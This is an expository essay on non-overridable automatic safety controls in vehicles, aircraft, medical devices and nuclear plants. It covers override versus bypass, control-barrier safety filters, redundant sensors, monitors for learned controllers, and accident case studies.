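# Automatic safety controls that people cannot override: the case for them, their risks, and the trade-off with human intervention

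## What makes a control non-overridable

A non-overridable control is an automatic safety control that the people at the scene cannot overrule while it acts. Engineers also call it hard protection. Some of these controls go largely unnoticed, such as the interlock that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut while it is very hot. Others, in aircraft, hospitals and driverless cars, are contentious because a control that prevents human error can also keep people from correcting the machine's mistakes.

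Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared three ways a car could respond when its driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind in the next lane. Sensors detect the approaching car and the driver's intention to change lanes, which shows early in more frequent glances at the side mirror. The driver's car could sound an alarm. It could stiffen the steering wheel slightly, so that the driver feels resistance but can still change lanes by pushing harder. Or it could ignore the steering input for a while and stay in its lane whatever the driver does with the wheel.

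The alarm is a warning, which signals that a command is dangerous but leaves it in force. The stiffened wheel is soft protection, an automatic control that resists a command but gives way if the person insists. Ignoring the driver's steering is hard protection. Authority is the power to decide whose command takes effect when person and machine disagree. The driver keeps authority under a warning or soft protection, but it passes to the car under hard protection.

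Young, Stanton and Harris, in *Driving automation*, treat authority as a matter of who holds the final veto. The flight computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft prevent a pilot from pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), even in an emergency. On Boeing's 777, a pilot can exceed a set limit by using more force than normal. Young and colleagues add that the split between limits a pilot can and cannot override may be a continuum. Steering wheels support this view, because they can be made anywhere from slightly to very stiff. If a wheel is too stiff for a particular driver to turn in the time available, that driver cannot override the protection.

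If the sensors mistake an empty lane for an occupied one, the machine makes a false intervention, meaning it blocks or replaces a command that was safe or necessary. A missed hazard occurs when the sensors fail to detect the faster car, or when the machine fails to act although the driver's inaction is the danger, as when the vehicle ahead brakes sharply and a distracted driver does nothing. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, a false intervention is equally probable under soft and hard protection because the same readings trigger both. The driver can still change lanes under soft protection by pushing through a stiff wheel, but loses that chance under hard protection.

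Many protections monitor a set of limits instead of another vehicle. A system's operating envelope is the range of speeds, angles, pressures or other values within which engineers consider it safe, and a system may have more than one. US guidance on autopilots, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), distinguishes a normal flight envelope from a limit flight envelope. The normal envelope covers the altitudes and speeds that the manufacturer sets for routine flying. The limit envelope is the outermost one and normally corresponds to the loads the structure has to bear. A hard protection at the edge of the normal envelope would deny the pilot much more of what the airframe could tolerate than one at the edge of the limit envelope.

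### Levels of automation and the separate scale of control

The usual way to describe how a person and a computer divide the work is a ten-level scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). At level 1 the person decides and does everything without the computer's help. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

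Sheridan's scale is not precise enough to define "non-overridable" as its top few levels. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how much the computer tells the person about what it has done, and their descriptions do not specify whether the person can reverse or halt the action once it has begun. Only level 10 clearly excludes an override. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

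Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that automation and human control are separate scales, whereas a single ladder implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. A phone camera ranks high on both because it sets focus and exposure by itself, yet the photographer can move the focus with a fingertip. Riding a bicycle involves a great deal of control and little automation, while an airbag is highly automated and gives people little control. A land mine is low on both, and is perhaps the most useful example because nobody can overrule it even though it has hardly any automation. Taking away the override is therefore a choice about human control, and designers can remove it from a simple machine or keep it in a sophisticated one.

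Two scales are still too coarse for some devices, because authority has to be assessed for each command. Shneiderman describes the pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief after surgery. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and an interlock then blocks another, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, and also limits the total over one to four hours. The patient has a good deal of control over the treatment in general but cannot make the pump give another dose too soon.

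### Override, bypass, emergency stop and temporary intervention

The FAA defines an override as something the crew does to prevent, oppose or alter what an automatic function is doing "without first disengaging that function". This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which can include pulling out a machine's plug. A pilot who pulls on the controls against an engaged autopilot is overriding it, but switching the autopilot off and then flying by hand does not count as an override. The US airworthiness rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) provide for overrides by requiring that an autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force.

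The FAA wording covers both attempted and successful overrides. Who has authority depends on whether the attempt succeeds, so an override is best understood as an act by which a person makes their command prevail over the machine's while the machine is working. Pulling on a control that does not respond is therefore a failed attempt at an override.

A bypass takes a protection out of service beforehand, with or without permission. For example, many trucks have a brake assistant that is meant to prevent rear-end collisions, but it can brake unnecessarily when cars join the motorway close in front. According to Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, some drivers therefore switch it off at such places and occasionally forget to switch it on again. An override would have affected only one episode of braking, whereas the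 bypass removes the protection in every emergency until the assistant is switched back on. Whether a control can be overridden is also independent of whether it can be bypassed, so a control that drivers cannot override in the moment may still be easy to disable beforehand.

An emergency stop shuts the machine down. That makes sense only where there is a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system without immediate danger, such as a stopped train or a shut-down reactor. An airliner at cruising altitude has no such state. Even where a safe state exists, the button can only halt the machine, so a machine with an emergency stop can still be non-overridable in every other respect. Stopping is also often expensive. Herrmann observes that when pressing the button means a costly interruption and a slow restart, people avoid it and let the process run or find a workaround.

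Herrmann proposes temporary intervention as a third option between shutting a system down and letting it run. The truck driver would press a button that suspends the brake assistant for a preset time, during which it stays active in the background. The assistant then comes back on automatically and signals this, so nobody has to remember to restore it. Similarly, a driver watching a car park itself could pause the manoeuvre until a group of small children has passed. Temporary intervention differs from reconfiguration, which changes the system's settings permanently. Herrmann suggests that if drivers press the button at every motorway junction, the assistant itself needs changing.

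Whether this suspension counts as an override depends on timing. If the driver presses the button while the truck is braking, and the braking stops, that is a temporary override. Pressing it half a kilometre before the junction is a short, authorised bypass. Herrmann also allows for a configuration in which the system ends the driver's intervention early if it might lead to danger, which leaves final control with the system. The scheme is a design argument, and Herrmann derived its categories of intervention from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, without experiments. But the risk that drivers will forget to switch a system back on does not depend on those categories, and it is a good reason to prefer a suspension that ends by itself to an off switch.

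### Four questions

Calling a control "non-overridable" is incomplete without saying who cannot override it, whether that is the operator, a passenger, a maintenance worker or staff in a remote centre. A complete description also states which command the restriction applies to, how long it lasts, and whether the designer or the law imposed it.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/24/EEC* (1992) set technical requirements for speed limiters on heavy vehicles. A 2009 regulation repealed it, but its text is still an unusually explicit specification of a control that people cannot override. It required that nobody be able to raise or remove the limit on a vehicle in use, "temporarily or permanently", so the limit had to last as long as the truck was on the road.

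The limiter overrides a much narrower range of commands than the duration suggests. It controls the fuel feed to the engine, and the directive forbids it to apply the service brakes. It therefore overrides only the demand for more power above the set speed, and leaves steering and braking entirely to the driver. It cannot guarantee that the truck stays at or below the set speed, and a truck with a working limiter can still run away downhill. Transport Canada says that no limiter lets a driver speed up briefly to overtake on level ground, but that on a descent the driver has to brake once the fuel has shut off.

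Seals and special tools can prevent a driver from adjusting the limiter while still allowing an authorised technician to do so. The Council of the European Communities required that seals, special tools or both be capable of protecting the device against unauthorised adjustment, which implies that some people are authorised to adjust it. In Northern Ireland, for example, the Department for Infrastructure's instructions for checking limiters allow only approved sealing centres or the vehicle agency's own staff to remove and replace the seals on older, non-digital tachographs (the instruments that record speed and driving time).

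The law determines which vehicles must have a speed limiter. Guidance from Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure (2026) requires one on, for example, a bus with a design weight above 10 tonnes first used after 1 January 1988. It exempts vehicles built so that they cannot exceed 100 km/h. Being built this way does not count as a non-overridable control, because nothing blocks the driver's commands. For flight protections on airliners, the choice between hard limits, which pilots cannot override, and soft limits, which they can, was largely left to manufacturers, and Airbus and Boeing chose differently.

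Another kind of speed limiter looks almost identical from the driver's seat but is soft, meaning that the driver can override it. The UNECE's *Draft Supplement 1 to Regulation No. 89* (2002), an amendment to a United Nations vehicle standard, provides for an adjustable limiter, for which the driver chooses the speed. The driver must be able to switch it on or off at any time, and to exceed the chosen speed by a positive action such as kickdown, a hard push of the accelerator to the floor. Flooring the accelerator can therefore override the adjustable limiter but not the fixed one, and the tests for the two devices reflect this. For the fixed limiter, the Council of the European Communities required the test driver to demand full acceleration until at least 30 seconds after the speed has settled. The truck passes if that speed exceeds the set speed by no more than 5 per cent or 5 km/h, whichever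 is greater. For the adjustable limiter, the UNECE test includes using the positive action to go at least 10 km/h past the chosen speed and holding that speed for 30 seconds, while a signal shows that the vehicle is over the chosen speed.

### Harder cases

In Shneiderman's account of lift design, the automation ensures that the doors open only at a floor, so passengers cannot open them between floors, while override controls let firefighters and moving crews do their work. Where those controls extend to the doors, the doors are non-overridable for passengers but not for firefighters or moving crews. If a firefighter turns a key before the journey and this suspends the normal rules until the key is turned back, the "override control" is more precisely an authorised bypass.

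A control can block one person but let another override it. In a design that researchers have tested in a hospital trial, the prescribing system blocks a doctor's dangerous order and directs the doctor to telephone the pharmacy, where a pharmacist can release the drug. The control is hard for the doctor, who cannot put the order through alone, but the hospital as a whole can still override it after a delay. A few minutes will hardly matter for most prescriptions, but for a patient who needs the drug at once, the delay may matter more than anything else about the design.

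The airbag easily fits the definition, since nobody in the car can overrule it while it inflates. But Shneiderman lists it among devices that leave no time for human intervention, so little is lost by not having an override. The airbag also doesn't block a command from the driver. It acts without one, as automatic brakes do when the driver is distracted, although a distracted driver might have been about to brake. A switch for turning off the passenger airbag when there is a child seat in front is a bypass, and it works because the driver uses it before the journey.

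A robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals stretches the definition furthest. The car in the lane-change example receives a command and ignores it, whereas the robotaxi's designer has removed the means of giving commands for steering, speed and braking throughout the ride. Vehicle regulators also have a role, since they decide whether such a car may carry the public. A pull-over button, if the car has one, is an emergency stop when it makes the car halt immediately, but only a request when the software chooses the time and place.

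Even when passengers cannot override a robotaxi, staff in a remote centre may be able to stop it or direct it around an obstacle. The car is then non-overridable for everyone inside, but not for the remote staff. Meaningful oversight requires the information, time, skill and power to change what the machine does. A remote operator with a stop button has some of that power, but cannot use it to prevent a collision if they learn of the danger only afterwards.

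## How a machine blocks or replaces a human command

To block a dangerous command, a machine must first measure its present state and predict where the command will lead. Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, listed the tasks for a vehicle that can overrule its driver (in this paper, "override" means the machine overruling the person). The system must continually monitor the vehicle's state, predict near-term risk, compute a way to reduce any substantial risk, and warn the driver if there is time. The driver keeps authority until the risk becomes grave. The automation then acts just in time, and only to return the vehicle to a safe state.

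A machine must predict well to act just in time. If it steps in too early, it takes away options the driver might have used well, and if it steps in too late, it cannot prevent the crash.

### From measurement to handing back control

The computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners change what the pilot's sidestick controls when the aircraft gets too close to a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which the oncoming air meets it, called the angle of attack, grows too large. Vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure this angle, and the computers compare it with a threshold below the stall. In ordinary flight, pulling the stick back commands a blend of pitch rate (how fast the nose rises) and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). Past the threshold, according to Niedermeier and Lambregts in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, the stick commands an angle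 of attack instead. Its central position holds the angle at which the protection began, and pulling it fully back gives the largest angle the system allows, so no stick position commands a stall.

The stall protection alters the pilot's command, whereas Airbus's high-speed protection opposes it. As the aircraft accelerates beyond its maximum operating speed, the computers command the nose up, overriding the pilot's nose-down input on the stick. The car in Inagaki and Sheridan's lane-change example goes further and discards the driver's steering input. For most of a journey, though, all these systems pass the person's commands through unchanged.

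Setting a threshold requires prediction, because engineers must place it far enough from the danger to leave room for a correction. Prediction is harder when other people are involved. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a safety system for human drivers in a car-racing simulator. If they had assumed that the nearest opponent would always do the worst thing possible, the system would have forbidden driving side by side, and therefore overtaking. They instead treated opponents as part of the environment and accepted that they could not guarantee no collisions.

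Designers also have to choose how long a protection stays on. One that switches off as soon as the reading recovers might switch on and off repeatedly near the threshold, but one that stays on can outlast the danger. In 2000, turbulence over the North Atlantic triggered the stall protection on an Airbus A340. The protection latched, meaning that it stayed on until the pilot released it. According to Niedermeier and Lambregts, a related function also commanded the high engine power normally used for abandoning a landing. The pilots did not touch the stick for 18 seconds. The aircraft held its angle of attack and climbed from 36,000 to 38,400 feet, at up to about 6,000 feet per minute, and came dangerously close to an A330 flying at 37,000 feet. A slight forward push on the stick would have released the protection, but the crew had received no sound or text alert that it was active.

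Returning control to people can be as risky as taking it from them. For factory machinery, a safety clause titled *Manual reset function*, posted on an engineers' forum, requires a protective stop to last until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person must then cancel the stop by a separate, deliberate action, and the reset itself must not set anything in motion. With such a reset, closing the guard on a press does not by itself restart the machine while a colleague is still inside.

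### Lockouts, limiters, shutdowns and takeovers

A start lockout acts only before the machine is running. A breath-alcohol interlock, for example, keeps a car's engine off until the driver gives a clean sample. The parked car is already safe, so the interlock needs only a yes-or-no test, with no plan for what to do next. If it wrongly blocks a sober driver, it strands them, which is usually a nuisance but could be dangerous on a remote road in winter.

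A limiter lets a person's commands through up to a set limit, as truck speed limiters and pain-relief pumps do. The person keeps control within that limit, so most of the risk comes from setting it wrongly or from situations that require exceeding it.

An automatic shutdown replaces every command with a single move to the safe state, so it is no use to an airliner in flight.

In a full takeover, the machine steers, brakes or flies by itself for a time. One of Atkins's two aircraft cases calls for a takeover because the crew is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, and just ignoring the pilot's input would leave it on the same course. A takeover needs a model of the surroundings and a plan that the computer keeps correcting, so it is much harder to verify than a lockout. It can also do more harm than a lockout when triggered by mistake, because it creates motion instead of only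 preventing it.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

Control engineers use the term safety filter for a program that receives a command and outputs the nearest safe one. The standard version comes from Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Let h be a safety margin that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. If the person commands u_h, the filter chooses the command u that

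minimises (u − u_h)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and k is a positive constant. The condition lets the margin shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller. Even if the person keeps pressing towards the danger, h falls no faster than h(0)·e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues allow more general functions of h in place of k·h. Computers can solve such problems fast enough for real machines: controllers of this general type have kept walking robots upright with 200 to 1,000 updates per second.

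Consider a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most a. Its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2a), so a natural margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a).

The command u is the car's acceleration, with braking as a negative value. Distance shrinks at the rate v, and speed changes at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − v·u/a. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

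u ≤ a(k·h/v − 1).

Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 6 m/s² and k = 1 per second. The stopping distance is 400/12 = 33.3 m, which leaves a margin of 16.7 m. The limit on u is 6 × (16.7/20 − 1) = −1 m/s², so if the driver presses the accelerator, the car brakes gently at 1 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², that command satisfies the condition and passes through unchanged.

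At the same speed, the limit depends on distance as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 (coasting) |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the driver in the example keeps the accelerator pressed, the braking grows to about 3.9 m/s² after one second and 4.9 m/s² after two. It never exceeds 6 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. Keeping the braking within their capacity depends on choosing the right margin. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues first used a simpler margin, a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel behind the car in front. In simulation the car kept its gap, but its acceleration and braking exceeded the usual comfort limits because the formula did not limit the force at the wheels. They then derived margins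 that include the braking limit.

In the car example, forbidding any shrinking of the margin (dh/dt ≥ 0) would require u ≤ −a, which means full braking however far away the obstacle is. The constant k sets how much freedom the driver has before full braking is required. With k = 0.5, the filter would brake at 3.5 m/s² for the same driver at 50 m. With k = 2, the driver could still accelerate at up to 4 m/s², but the filter would have to brake much harder later.

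The guarantee depends on accurate inputs. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the true stopping distance is 50 m and the margin is zero. The car needs full braking at once, but a filter that still assumes 6 m/s² applies only 1 m/s².

As k grows very large, the filter does not intervene until the margin is gone, then brakes as hard as possible. Oh and colleagues compared this kind of last-resort takeover with a smooth filter that stays close to the driver's command. In their simulator experiment, 29 people drove for ten minutes with the smooth filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no help. The smooth filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3 per cent against 19.7 per cent), but its average change to the driver's input was much smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the researchers' scale). The smooth filter greatly reduced failures compared with unassisted driving, but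 the two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and did not differ significantly from the unassisted group in this respect.

Fewer interventions do not necessarily make people feel freer. But feeling in control is different from having authority, since the software issued the final command under both filters. The participants were also university volunteers in a stationary simulator, where a crash had no consequences for them.

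The same mathematics can restrain the machine instead of the person. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, filter the help that an automatic system adds to a pilot's command, and switching the help off always satisfies the filter's conditions. They are concerned that faulty assistance can distort the measurements that determine how much assistance to allow, so they calculate how the aircraft would have behaved under the pilot alone and keep the real aircraft close to that baseline. In simulations of an F-16 following pitch commands, this stopped the limits from drifting under unsafe assistance. The method does not guard against the pilot's mistakes, because its proof assumes a well-trained pilot who can keep the aircraft stable without help.

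### Redundant sensors and shared faults

A filter that receives a false distance will calculate the wrong command perfectly. Engineers therefore often install three separate channels, each with its own sensor, and let the machine act on what at least two of them report. This is two-out-of-three voting. If each channel errs independently with probability p = 0.01, the vote is wrong only when two or three channels are wrong together:

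3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003.

The vote is thus about 34 times less likely to err than a single channel. It also balances false interventions against missed hazards. If any one of the three channels could trigger the protection, a hazard would be missed only if all three failed, a one-in-a-million chance, but the probability of a false alarm would rise to almost 3 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would swap the two probabilities.

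The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose that one in ten of each channel's errors comes from a cause that affects all three at once, such as ice, a bad calibration or a programming mistake. The shared cause makes the vote wrong with probability 0.001. Adding the remaining independent errors brings the total to about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure. Better individual sensors would hardly help, because eliminating every independent error would still leave 0.001. If all the errors were shared, the vote would be no better than one channel. Two faulty sensors can also outvote a working one. Niedermeier and Lambregts report that this happened on an A320 in 2008, when ice froze two of its three angle-of-attack vanes and the computers rejected the working one.

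Running the same program on two units protects against a broken circuit in one of them, but not against a mistake in the program. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, describes such a mistake in the Ariane 5 rocket, which had two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby. On its first flight in 1996, code reused from Ariane 4 tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it, and the active unit shut down. The standby unit could not take over because it had failed 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

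The usual defence is diversity, meaning channels that differ in design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns of the same problem in reactors. Its *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), which explains how NRC staff review plants against an engineering standard for safety systems, notes that programming errors can defeat hardware redundancy and calls for several layers of defence.

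Redundant sensors also cannot compensate for a shared fault in the equipment that acts on their signals. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* records that a reactor at Salem failed to shut down automatically on 22 February 1983 and again three days later. Each time, the protection system sent the trip signal, but both breakers that should have opened stayed closed. The NRC attributed this to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that open the breakers. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times.

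### Dropping a protection or completing it

When two of three sensors agree, a computer can discard the third reading. If only two sensors remain and they disagree, it can detect the fault but not identify which reading is wrong. Fly-by-wire airliners respond to serious disagreements by dropping some of their protections. Airbus aircraft turn stick movements into control movements under sets of rules called laws. Normal Law has the full set of protections. Alternate Law has fewer and, for example, no longer prevents a stall if the computers lose valid airspeed data. In Direct Law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly and the pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft have comparable backup modes.

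A hard protection that acts on a false angle-of-attack reading could push down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, and the pilot could not override it. Returning authority to the pilot is less harmful, but the pilot must then fly with unreliable instruments and an aircraft that handles differently. Niedermeier and Lambregts conclude from the accident record that airline pilots do not perform well when the required procedures suddenly change. Airbus crews can also bypass the protections by selecting an alternate law, which lets them fly beyond the normal limits, so even a hard protection may depend on a setting the crew can change.

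A reactor has a safe state, so a failure can be made to put it in that state. Carrone describes this principle as "de-energize-to-trip", meaning that a loss of power or of a control signal triggers the protective action instead of preventing it.

Once a reactor protection system starts a protective action, it must also complete it. Under the NRC guidance on the IEEE 603 standard, reviewers should check the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, which hold a protective command so that the action can finish. The completion requirement appears in two clauses of the standard, one for the safety system as a whole and one for the equipment that carries out its commands. An older standard, IEEE 279, as quoted by the NRC, defined a protective function to include sensing, signal processing and "the initiation and completion of the protective action".

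Without a seal-in, the early effects of a protective action could cancel it before it finished. For example, high pressure might trigger a shutdown, and the first part of the shutdown might lower the pressure. If the command then lapsed, the control rods or valves might stop halfway, and the pressure could rise again. Where appropriate, the NRC allows the seal-in to be delayed until the system has confirmed that the protective command is valid, provided that the system still responds quickly enough. A brief electrical disturbance therefore need not lock the plant into an unnecessary shutdown.

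Operators can start the action too. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* advised that manual initiation should depend on as little equipment as possible and that, once begun, the action should likewise go to completion. At Salem, operators started a protection that the machine had failed to carry out. A designer can let people start a protection while restricting their power to stop it.

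Reactor rules also treat bypasses asymmetrically. An operator may suspend a protection when it would otherwise trip needlessly, for example in an operating mode it was not intended for. When conditions change and the protection is needed again, the system must remove the bypass automatically, and the NRC guidance specifies that "the reactor operator shall have no role in such removal". Herrmann's self-ending suspension of a truck's brake assistant works the same way, except that it ends on a timer instead of when conditions change.

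### Learned controllers and simple monitors

A fixed threshold is relatively easy to certify. Under the NRC guidance, reviewers should confirm that the threshold is far enough from normal operation to make accidental trips unlikely, and far enough from the safety limit for the protection to act in time. Engineers can inspect the rule, test it just above and just below the threshold, and calculate both margins.

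A learned controller, such as a neural network trained on examples, has no single number for engineers to inspect. It may respond well to every situation in a test and badly to one that lies between them. Testing alone cannot rule this out. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, and retraining the network gives them less reason to rely on the old results. Carrone argues that software faults in general come from design, not random wear, and that establishing high reliability by testing would take impracticably long. A program that applies a threshold, however, can be short enough for engineers to check by reading it.

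One way researchers have tried to prove properties of neural networks is to train a network to act as a certificate, a function like the margin h that is supposed to show that the system stays safe. A certificate learned from data gives no guarantee by itself, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) explains that somebody still has to check whether the network meets the conditions of a certificate. A solver can do this by turning the network and the physical system into a large logical formula, or a program can search the range of possible states systematically. The effort grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten test values per variable make a million combinations for 6 variables and a trillion for 12. The paper proposes checking the certificate while the system runs.

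Oh and colleagues had no simple formula for the margin of a racing car on a track, so they trained a neural network to estimate it. The near absence of failures in the racing experiment is good evidence that the filter worked in that simulator, but it does not prove that the network's estimate is right everywhere.

The alternative to proving a complex controller safe is to limit what it can do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system normally run by a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe. A monitor checks whether it is still safe to leave that controller in charge and, if not, switches to a simpler, safe controller. Engineers originally devised the scheme to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering those systems.

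*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that learned systems should not have unconstrained authority, because their perception is uncertain and they meet situations their designers did not foresee. The safe controller can be less capable than the learned one, since it only needs to keep the system safe, or bring it back to safety, within a defined operating envelope. For instance, a delivery robot's learned controller might plan a route through a crowd, while its safe controller can only stop.

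The car example shows why this makes verification easier. If a neural network proposes the car's acceleration, a monitor can calculate a(k·h/v − 1) from four numbers and switch to the brakes whenever the proposal exceeds the result. Engineers can verify this calculation without knowing how the network chose the acceleration, and they don't have to verify it again when someone retrains the network. But the monitor still depends on an accurate distance d. If another neural network estimates d from camera images and misses the obstacle, the monitor can approve a fatal command. The monitor therefore needs reliable measurements, preferably from a sensor that does not share the learned system's faults.

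The monitor must also switch to the safe controller early enough for it to recover, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system. A cautious rule will often interrupt a learned controller that would have acted correctly.

Regulators are moving towards the same division of labour. *GURU* (2026), which applies the arrangement to teams of AI agents, reports that European and US aviation guidance places learned components within a process that includes independent verification, and that a joint standard from the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE is still in development. For nuclear plants, the NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, according to its assessment of gaps in its rules.

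The monitor does the same calculation whether a neural network or a driver proposes the command. Overriding the driver is harder to justify, however, because the driver may have seen something the sensors missed.

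## The argument for removing the override

The case for overruling people does not depend on machines being better judges in general. It concerns particular situations, and it has four premises:

1. In some identifiable situations, people act wrongly, act too late or intend harm.
2. In those situations, the machine judges and acts better than the person.
3. If people have an override, they will use it in just those situations.
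4. Warnings and training do not prevent this.

The conclusion is that designers should remove the override in those situations and keep it elsewhere. "Identifiable" must mean that the machine can recognise the situation while it is happening, not just that investigators can recognise it afterwards.

In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel argues that automation should override people only when immediate action is essential to prevent an accident. People are best at dealing with the unexpected, in Harel's view, but under stress they fall back on reactions that suit normal operation. Harel relies on well-documented transport accidents and concedes that investigations tend to cover only the costly events.

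Most of the evidence for the argument comes from accident reports, and there may be no report when somebody's override prevents an accident. The reports therefore show that people misuse overrides, but not how often they do so compared with using them well. This evidence can't support the claim that people will use an override in just the wrong situations. The argument needs only the weaker claim that, in the situations where a designer removes the override, its harmful uses would have outweighed its useful ones.

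### When people misjudge the situation

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, illustrates this argument well. A relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically because the pressure was low. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising and concluded that the system had too much water. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they shut one down and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction. Roughly half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident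 if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The automatic system was right because it followed the simple rule of adding water when pressure was low. The operators had far more information, but some of it misled them. A light on their panel showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve was shut.

Better training might have prevented the mistake. The operators' instructors had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send its customers clearer instructions, but they did not reach Three Mile Island in time. Although the accident is good evidence that people will turn off a protection they need, it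 is poor evidence that they would do so after being taught when to leave it on.

The NRC let operators keep the override but told plants of this type to leave the pumps running until, among other conditions, the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. A permanent block would also have been dangerous, because emergency pumps sometimes start needlessly, and if nobody can stop them they can overfill the system and force water out through the relief valves. An interlock could enforce the NRC's temperature condition by preventing anyone from stopping the pumps while the water is close to boiling. If the temperature and pressure readings were right, operators could still stop the pumps after a needless start, but not when the core might be uncovered.

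Before the mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany, an automatic system gave the correct instructions but could not carry them out. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same height. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units communicate to choose opposite manoeuvres. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

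TCAS had better information than the controller, whose radar picture lagged behind events and who did not know what TCAS had told either crew. But TCAS only advises, so the Tupolev's crew ignored a warning rather than overriding an automatic control. The accident therefore mainly supports the claim that warnings are not enough, as do trials in which people ignored warnings.

Here too, however, clear instructions had not yet been tried. German investigators reported in 2004 that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, and narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft. The violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. International rules are now clear that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts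 with a controller's instruction.

Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre by itself, but pilots can disconnect it. A version they could not disconnect would have made the Tupolev climb. It would also fly the manoeuvre when the other aircraft's transponder was reporting a false altitude, even if the pilots could see that aircraft well above or below them.

Crews can also defer to a controller where no machine is available to correct them. In June 2024, an IndiGo crew approaching Mumbai saw another airliner still on the runway, asked the controller whether to continue, and landed about 465 metres behind it as it took off. Free Press Journal's *What Led to 2024 Mumbai Airport Runway Incursion?* recounts the findings of India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB). The crew's manual prohibited landing on an occupied runway, even with a clearance. TCAS,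 though excellent at 36,000 feet, gave neither aircraft a warning because it is inhibited so close to the ground. The argument for removing the override therefore requires both a situation in which people err and a machine that judges that situation better.

### Protections disabled in advance

Chernobyl is much weaker evidence than Three Mile Island that operators cannot be trusted with safety systems, though it is often cited as proof. Before the accident on 26 April 1986, the operators had bypassed safety systems rather than overridden them. They had switched off the emergency cooling system for a test and blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test if it failed.

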